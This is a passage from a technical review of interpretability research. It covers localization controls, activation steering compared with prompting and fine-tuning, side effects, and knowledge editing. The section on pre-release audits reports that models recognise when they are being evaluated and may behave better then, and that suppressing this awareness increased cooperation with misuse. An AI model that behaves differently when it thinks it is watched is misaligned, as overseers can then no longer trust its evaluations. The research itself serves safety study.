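*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to separate the claims that different kinds of evidence can support. If activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes refusal, then intervening there has an effect under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks. Similarly, if ablating a circuit (a connected set of components) changes a behaviour, then the ablation has an effect, but another circuit might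 also account for the behaviour.

### Optimised edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch tested the circular argument by repeating inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B. They used 60% of the TruthfulQA questions for training and chose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads by probe accuracy. They then steered those heads, and 16 random sets of 16 heads, with difference-of-means vectors at a range of strengths.

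Steering the chosen heads scored clearly higher on the usual measure, truthfulness multiplied by informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. With this random control, the result is strong evidence by the standards of most papers.

The same activations determine which attention heads the probes select and which steering vectors those heads receive. At a head where true and false answers produce similar activations, the probe is inaccurate, and the steering vector, which is the difference between the two mean activations, is mostly noise. Steering that head might fail because the vector is bad, even if a better one would work.

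Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They turned the training questions into 6,560 pairs of a true and a false answer and trained on them with IPO, an objective normally used to teach models which answers people prefer. For each pair, it minimises

[log((p₊/p₊⁰) / (p₋/p₋⁰)) − 1/(2τ)]²

where p₊ and p₋ are the current probabilities of the true and false answers, p₊⁰ and p₋⁰ are their original values, and τ sets how far the training should go. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1, so the true answer should become e (about 2.7) times more likely relative to the false one. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and the factor is about 148. Wang and Veitch tried values across this range.

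The edit is a rank-one LoRA on each layer's attention output matrix W, written so that it adds

⟨a, o⟩ Wb

to the residual stream. Here o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and a and b are trained. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set the entries of b for every other head to zero.

Optimised edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training with all heads available. Optimised edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well, even though the simple vectors had barely any effect at those same random heads. Without this comparison, the result at the chosen heads would have looked like the best evidence for localization that an edit could give.

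Because editing 16 heads might leave too much room for optimisation, Wang and Veitch sampled 24 heads at random and optimised an edit at each one separately. Five of these single-head edits matched the result of training with all heads, and none of those five heads had a highly accurate probe.

The single-head result largely explains the result for 16. If 5 in 24 heads are each enough on their own, a random set of 16 has about a 98% chance, 1 − (19/24)¹⁶, of containing at least one of them. The single-head result also shows that location matters, because the other 19 heads fell short, but the probes didn't identify the heads that worked. The sample had only 24 heads, so the true share that are enough on their own could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large.

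The edits are less local than they sound. Wang and Veitch restrict b but not a, so the strength ⟨a, o⟩ depends on every head in the layer. An edit at one head trains 128 numbers that determine what it writes and 4,096 that determine when. An edit at a random head can therefore respond to information in a chosen head nearby. The experiment is good evidence that it often doesn't matter which head an edit writes through, but not that the information could come from anywhere. Holding the strength constant would separate these two claims. Wang and Veitch let it vary because they wanted to get close to the best possible edit.

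### Explaining the unmodified model

A defender of the chosen heads could reply that optimisation can create a behaviour almost anywhere in a model. Even if an optimiser can produce truthful answers without the 16 heads, those heads might still explain how the unmodified model distinguishes true answers from false ones.

The reply is compatible with the results, but accepting it means abandoning the original argument. If optimisation can succeed almost anywhere, its success at the chosen heads is not evidence for them either. That evidence has to come from the unmodified model.

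Wang and Veitch's distinction between two kinds of score offers a partial test. Multiple-choice scores compare the probabilities of fixed answers, which is closer to measuring what a model "knows", while the main score judges the text it generates. A model that gives a true answer a probability of 0.002 and a false one 0.001 passes the multiple-choice question, but 99.7% of the time it writes neither answer. With optimised edits, the chosen heads had no advantage in generated text but did slightly better on multiple choice. That is roughly what one would expect if they held knowledge that other parts of the model turn into text.

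The multiple-choice advantage is weak support, though, because it also comes from edited models and was smaller than the advantage with simple vectors. The probes were trained on fixed question-answer pairs, the same format as multiple choice, so the heads may be special only for that format. Wang and Veitch add that even if knowledge did have a real location, finding it wouldn't show where to steer. Monitoring the model through those heads still wouldn't be safe, because changes elsewhere can alter what it writes.

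A more direct test, which requires no optimisation, would be to patch the 16 heads in the unmodified model with activations from false answers and see whether truthfulness falls more than it does when random sets of 16 heads are patched. A large drop would support the reply, but the absence of a drop would be harder to interpret, since redundant heads might compensate for the patched ones.

### When several explanations fit

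Even with full access to the unmodified model, researchers may not be able to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

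The network is small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of about 536 ways to interpret each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

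The numbers probably overstate the disagreement. A working subnetwork still works after one adds a connection that makes no difference, so some of the 85 may be near-copies. Running a subnetwork alone also shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does inside the whole network. But the problem grew with network size, as the median number of interpreted subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so each behaviour may have fewer possible explanations, but nobody can count them.

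In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) fit a map between a network's activations and the steps of an algorithm. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted search for such a map can match any network to any algorithm. In practice, they got a perfect match using untrained language models with random weights, on the task of working out who received something.

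Their result resembles Wang and Veitch's, since in both cases enough optimisation finds a fit where there is little or nothing to find. It also suggests that the amount of fitting required may be informative even when success isn't, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. One could test this on the truthfulness heads by gradually increasing the number of trained parameters at chosen and random heads, and checking which need fewer to reach a given score.

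Directions have the same problem as locations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the linear estimate of a steering vector's effect on the logits, αJv, where J is the matrix of gradients of the logits. If some direction v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the two vectors steer identically. For example, if later layers read only the first of two coordinates, (1, 0) and (1, 5) do the same thing. The proof covers small doses, and J changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to be inert on every prompt to make the vectors fully interchangeable.

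Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Classifier scores for the resulting text differed by an average of only 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But the added vectors did change the logits. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9.

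Venkatesh and Kurapath compare that second movement with the gap between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length. In Qwen, the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. It would be about 0.71 if later layers responded equally to every direction, because the random vector is √2 times as far from v as the perturbed vector is. Llama's ratios of 0.47–0.68 are better evidence that some directions matter less. The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues traced are clearer evidence, because they pointed in quite different directions but acted through mostly the same connections.

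Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues grant that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. For example, someone who wants to stop a model from refusing harmless requests can use any vector that does it. But someone who proposes to monitor honesty by watching 16 heads needs those heads to be the only route, or at least a necessary one. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which alternative explanations the evidence can't tell apart, so readers know which kind of claim they are getting.

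### Controls for a localization claim

Each alternative explanation for a successful intervention calls for its own control.

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The change would have worked at most sites | Make the same kind of change at random sites |
| Any disturbance of that size would have had the effect | Apply random changes of matched magnitude at the chosen site |
| The change suppresses an output whether it is right or wrong | Apply it to correct cases |
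| The site, direction or dose fits only the examples used to choose it | Test on held-out data |
| The researchers settled on a measure or a theory after seeing the results | Fix the predictions and pass marks beforehand |

Random sites need as much optimisation as the chosen one, or the comparison repeats the flaw in the simple truthfulness vectors. The comparison also needs enough random draws. Agarwal and colleagues compared their chosen layers with 40 random sets of five layers. In three held-out tests, removing the sign direction from the chosen layers lowered the lead more than removing it from any of the random sets. If the chosen layers were no different from the rest, they would have a 1 in 41 chance of coming first in one such test.

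Random directions of matched magnitude are an easier control to pass, because most random directions do very little. This control still needs care when researchers test many doses. Random directions crossed Jing and colleagues' 95% threshold for 9.5% of questions, because either suppression or enhancement could count as an effect, so the fair baseline is 9.5% rather than zero.

Correct cases and held-out data catch different failures. For example, the sign edit worked on new faulty solutions but failed on correct ones. For unlearning, testing on new examples in the same format may not be enough either, because the model could still identify the athletes' sports in multiple-choice questions.

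Committing to predictions in advance is most useful when the predictions fail. After their two forecasting rules failed, Zavattari and colleagues could probably have found a third that fitted all five model families without explaining anything, but they had agreed beforehand to stop.

The attribution method needs its own control. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the standard analysis of the time found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Running the same attribution on an untrained copy of the model shows how convincing the output looks when there is no learned behaviour to find.

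Which controls are necessary depends on the claim. Researchers who claim only that a steering vector works can skip the comparison with random sites, but they still need to test on held-out data and on cases the model already got right. The comparison with random sites becomes essential if they claim that the behaviour is located at the chosen site.

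## Comparison with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, and side effects

Prompting a model or fine-tuning it on examples can also change its behavior, and neither requires knowledge of its internals. Attribution-guided editing and steering are therefore worth the extra work only if they work better or do less damage.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. It has two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it, and covers 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from labels that language models had written for existing SAE features.

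In the steering task, each method has to work a concept such as baseball into answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model then judges each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is 0, the final score is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets a final score of 1.5, but an answer that only talks about baseball gets 0, however fluent it is. Stronger steering tends to lower the relevance score, so it doesn't always raise the final score.

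| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE features | 0.165 |

The prompting baseline puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning), in second place, trains on examples as fine-tuning does, but it freezes the weights and learns a change to the activations, so one could also call it steering. The large gap in the table is therefore between methods that train their changes and methods that take a direction from averages or from an SAE. Xu and colleagues found the same gap between trained and difference-of-means vectors on ten AxBench concepts.

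Difference of means did much better on the detection task, where it came first. SAE features weren't competitive on either task.

### SAE features with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench didn't do SAEs justice. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually promotes something else, steering with it will get a low score even if it works perfectly well for that other concept. Instead of machine-written labels, they used the tags that people had given to their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics:

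1. Run Gemma-2-9B and its SAE on the posts, and record the share of tokens in each post on which each feature is active.
2. For each feature and tag, predict that a post has the tag if this share is above a threshold. Score the predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.
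5. For each match, generate 20 answers at each of 20 doses and choose the best dose, using separate answers for the choice and for the final score.

On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned without four of the forums and one of the two layers, which makes the result more convincing. The chosen features still steered better than random ones when they kept their original machine-written labels, so better labels don't explain the whole gain. Removing the output score made only a modest difference.

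Prompting still did better. It also scored higher than it had in AxBench, perhaps because a short tag is easier to follow than a machine-written description. The LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, and LoRA might also have improved with simpler ones.

The supervision required a large collection of tagged posts and 400 trial answers for each feature. The procedure also starts from the SAE and finds concepts for which the SAE has a good feature. Most people who want to steer a model start with a concept, and the SAE may have no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage", more useful for checking what a feature does than for changing a model in production.

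### A comparison that counts side effects

AxBench measures only the concept, relevance and fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of general knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness, jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests, for a total of eleven measures of side effects. They compared 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models.

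No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing larger side effects on average. A-PSR, a trained method that steers every layer and varies its strength from token to token, came closest to prompting on the concept alone. In the 9B model, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their range.

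The table shows part of a test on 50 concepts in the 2B model. The first three columns give changes on the 0–2 scales for English instructions. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
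| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The average of eleven measures depends on how much weight each one gets, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. When all weightings were equally likely, no other method beat prompting on both counts at once in over 99.8% of them. When the weightings concentrated on a few measures, this held in 89% of them for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. But someone who wants the concept expressed as strongly as possible, and can accept less relevant answers, would do better with A-PSR.

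The ratings are also noisy. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of judge as AxBench. In an earlier check, this kind of judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, which is about how well the human raters agreed with one another (0.57).

These benchmarks provide little evidence about how well attribution works for choosing where to steer. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for all methods that act at a single layer, because earlier work did. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% through the larger one, and other layers might have worked better.

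The task also suits prompting, because instruction-tuned models are trained extensively to write about whatever a prompt asks for. Prompting does worse when the model can't easily follow the instruction. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can judge an argument's logic without being swayed by whether its conclusion is believable. On a score that penalises this bias, it reports 95.0 for steering Qwen-2.5-7B on English arguments, compared with 81.7 for prompting the model to reason step by step and 98.6 for fine-tuning. For Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 98.3, 69.9 and 98.8. Steering also suppresses the content of the text, and performance on factual questions fell sharply.

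### Side effects as the dose rises

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped the side effects of steering in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours and measured the effect on 67. For each direction, they found the range of doses that left the text coherent and generated answers to 96 prompts at five doses within it. A judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They then fitted a line to the scores to estimate how much each behaviour changed per unit of dose.

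Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or 22–33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The typical significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points over the full range of doses, while random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. A single trade-off, roughly between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects.

The similarity between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of these side effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best variant explained 23%. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Low similarity to the refusal direction also did not indicate that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

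Ong and colleagues predicted side effects more accurately by using ordinary text to estimate how a change at one layer affects a later one, then applying probes to the estimated effect. Without any steering, this method correctly predicted the direction of major side effects (increase or decrease) in 68–78% of cases.

The damage to general ability depends heavily on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty at the strengths chosen for use. One method kept MMLU accuracy within about 3 points of the original, while the other two lowered it by about 13 and 16 points. At higher strengths, one of the methods reduced the score on another test to below the 25% expected from guessing. Very weak steering can be harmless or even helpful. Yang and colleagues found small gains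 on some unrelated tests, which disappeared or became losses when they reversed the steering direction.

A steering vector can make a model less safe with little change in its MMLU score. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering typically changed MMLU and trivia scores by less than 5% but made jailbreaks more successful. Tests of a steering vector therefore need to measure safety separately from ability.

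### Facts that should change too

For a weight edit, leaving neighbouring facts alone is only half the job, because some other facts should change with the edited one. RippleEdits, the source of the "Popular" test that Cao and colleagues used for MEGA, checks both. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a different sibling. Cao and colleagues describe four kinds of question:

| Question | Correct answer after the edit |
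|---|---|
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The new sibling's profession |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The new sibling |
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | The new sibling |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Questions like the one about the profession are especially hard, because the model has to use the new name to look up another fact. The question about Paisley Park also takes two steps, but its answer is the name the edit taught the model to produce. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tests the harder kind with 213 questions per model. Fine-tuning and CaKE, an existing editing method, each got about 30% right. The paper's method, LEGIBLE, did better than the unedited model did on the same chains with the original facts.

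A patching experiment suggests why the others failed. Inserting a representation of the correct intermediate name let the unedited model complete the next step only if the insertion was made by the middle layers. If a new fact becomes available later than this, the model may still be able to answer a direct question, but it may be too late to look up anything else. Using localization to find where the new fact must be available is more promising than using it to find where the old fact was stored, because it concerns what the rest of the model can do with the new fact.

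Scores on implied facts depend a lot on how strict the test is. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that its method, JNO, beat the best existing one by 6.3% on two-step questions and 15.8% on four-step questions in LLaMA3-8B. But the test counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. The methods also received the other edited facts in each chain, so they didn't have to identify which facts should change.

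### Thousands of edits in sequence

Keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits, and small amounts of damage can build up. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed one fact at a time in Llama-3-8B. MEMIT's performance collapsed after about 400 edits and AlphaEdit's after about 4,000.

They trace the collapse to the size of the edited matrix. With the covariance term left out for simplicity, a ROME-style edit changes the squared size of W by

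‖W_new‖² − ‖W_old‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where k is the key, v_old the old value and v_new the new one. In the earlier example with the identity matrix, the squared size of W is 2, and replacing the value (1, 0) with (0, 1) leaves it at 2. Replacing it with (0, 3) raises it to 2 + (9 − 1)/1 = 10.

In practice, the new values tend to be larger than the old ones, and they get larger as W grows. Each edit therefore makes the next one bigger, and W grows roughly exponentially. Liu and colleagues address this with norm anchoring, which rescales each new value to the average size it would have in the unedited model. If W then grows too much, the old values become larger than the new ones, and the next edits shrink W.

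The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after all 20,877 CounterFact edits. The percentages show how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one on edited prompts and paraphrases, and how often it does the reverse for neighbouring subjects. The fluency score falls when the model's text becomes repetitive.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Fluency |
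|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% | 569 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 62.0% | 40.9% | 326 |
| MEMIT | 51.0% | 51.0% | 49.1% | 244 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 555 |
| Norm anchoring | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 620 |

MEMIT scores close to 50% on all three measures, no better than chance. Norm anchoring does far better, but even with it, the share of neighbouring facts that survive falls by almost a third. Fine-tuning also beats norm anchoring on some measures. In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning carried over to 69.3% of paraphrases, compared with 55.1% for norm anchoring.

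When the edits fail, the model's general ability collapses too. Liu and colleagues tested edited models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and scores with the older methods fell almost to zero within about 4,000 edits. With norm anchoring, scores on most tasks held up through the whole sequence. *HiEdit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different set of facts, where most methods declined sharply after 5,000 edits and its own method performed strongly up to 20,000.

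The number of separate updates may matter more than the number of facts edited. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to put 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single update and left most neighbouring facts intact. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), MEMIT made 100 edits at a time in LLaMA3 and remained stable for about ten rounds, or 1,000 edits, before collapsing.

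The longest-lasting editing methods seem to last because they control the size of each change. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *More Edits, More Stable* that the recent durable methods all use running statistics to normalise the gradients used to calculate updates. Removing this step caused immediate collapse. With it, early edits could even make later ones more successful. None of these remedies depends on finding a better layer.

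### Steering in audits before release

Developers have begun to steer their own production models, mainly to investigate them. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated and measure its behaviour in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. This mattered because the model had become increasingly aware of evaluations, as Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform*.

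In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the approach for Claude Opus 4.6, running its automated audits and its tests for deception and sycophancy with steering applied. In the same assessment, Anthropic also tried SAE features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, as practical tools.

The independent digest *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppressing the vectors in the later Claude Mythos Preview made the model cooperate more with human misuse and harmful system prompts. The suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the steered model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes an investigation in which positive emotions made destructive actions more common by reducing deliberation.

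The model may cooperate more with misuse because it doesn't suspect a test, or because of a side effect of the vector. Ong and colleagues found dozens of side effects for a typical direction, and steering can weaken safety behaviour while leaving general ability intact. Testing random vectors of the same size would rule out general disturbance as the cause, but not a side effect specific to this direction.

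All of these are temporary changes made to learn something about a model. They aren't evidence that steering or weight editing is ready to permanently correct a released model. The closest developers have come to such a correction is Ai2's work on Olmo 3, which traced harmful compliance to individual training pairs, but that correction would be made by changing the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 progress update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and lowered the priority of SAE research.

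### When a guided change is worth making

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, recommend changing the weights when a change should be permanent and apply everywhere, prompting for quick and exploratory changes, and steering for changes that are local, conditional or temporary. They also rate steering as more specific than prompting, based on their reading of earlier papers. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that prompting is more specific, at least for adding a concept to a text.

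Control while the model runs is the best-supported reason to steer. Users can vary the strength of steering continuously and use a detector to turn it on only when needed. In Zavattari and colleagues' agent study, steering gated in this way removed most of Qwen's failures, while an instruction in the prompt made them worse. The method required access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have. Steering can also be undone, but this isn't an advantage over prompting, since anyone can delete a prompt.

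Steering can also work with very few trained parameters. Adila and colleagues used a small steering module, but it acted after every layer, so attribution did not help reduce the number of parameters. Restricting a LoRA update to the located layers also reduces that number, but it reliably beat updating all layers in only one of the five model families Zavattari and colleagues tested. Some steering methods also need less data. In Yang and colleagues' tests, difference of means kept much of its effect with only a few examples, although its full effect was small.

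Good evidence shows that weight edits preserve other knowledge better than ordinary fine-tuning does. ROME preserved far more neighbouring facts than fine-tuning after single edits, and norm anchoring had a smaller advantage after 20,877 edits. But these methods also limit how much other outputs change, so fine-tuning with similar limits would be a fairer comparison. Attribution probably contributes little to the advantage, since Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between tracing effects and damage to neighbouring facts.
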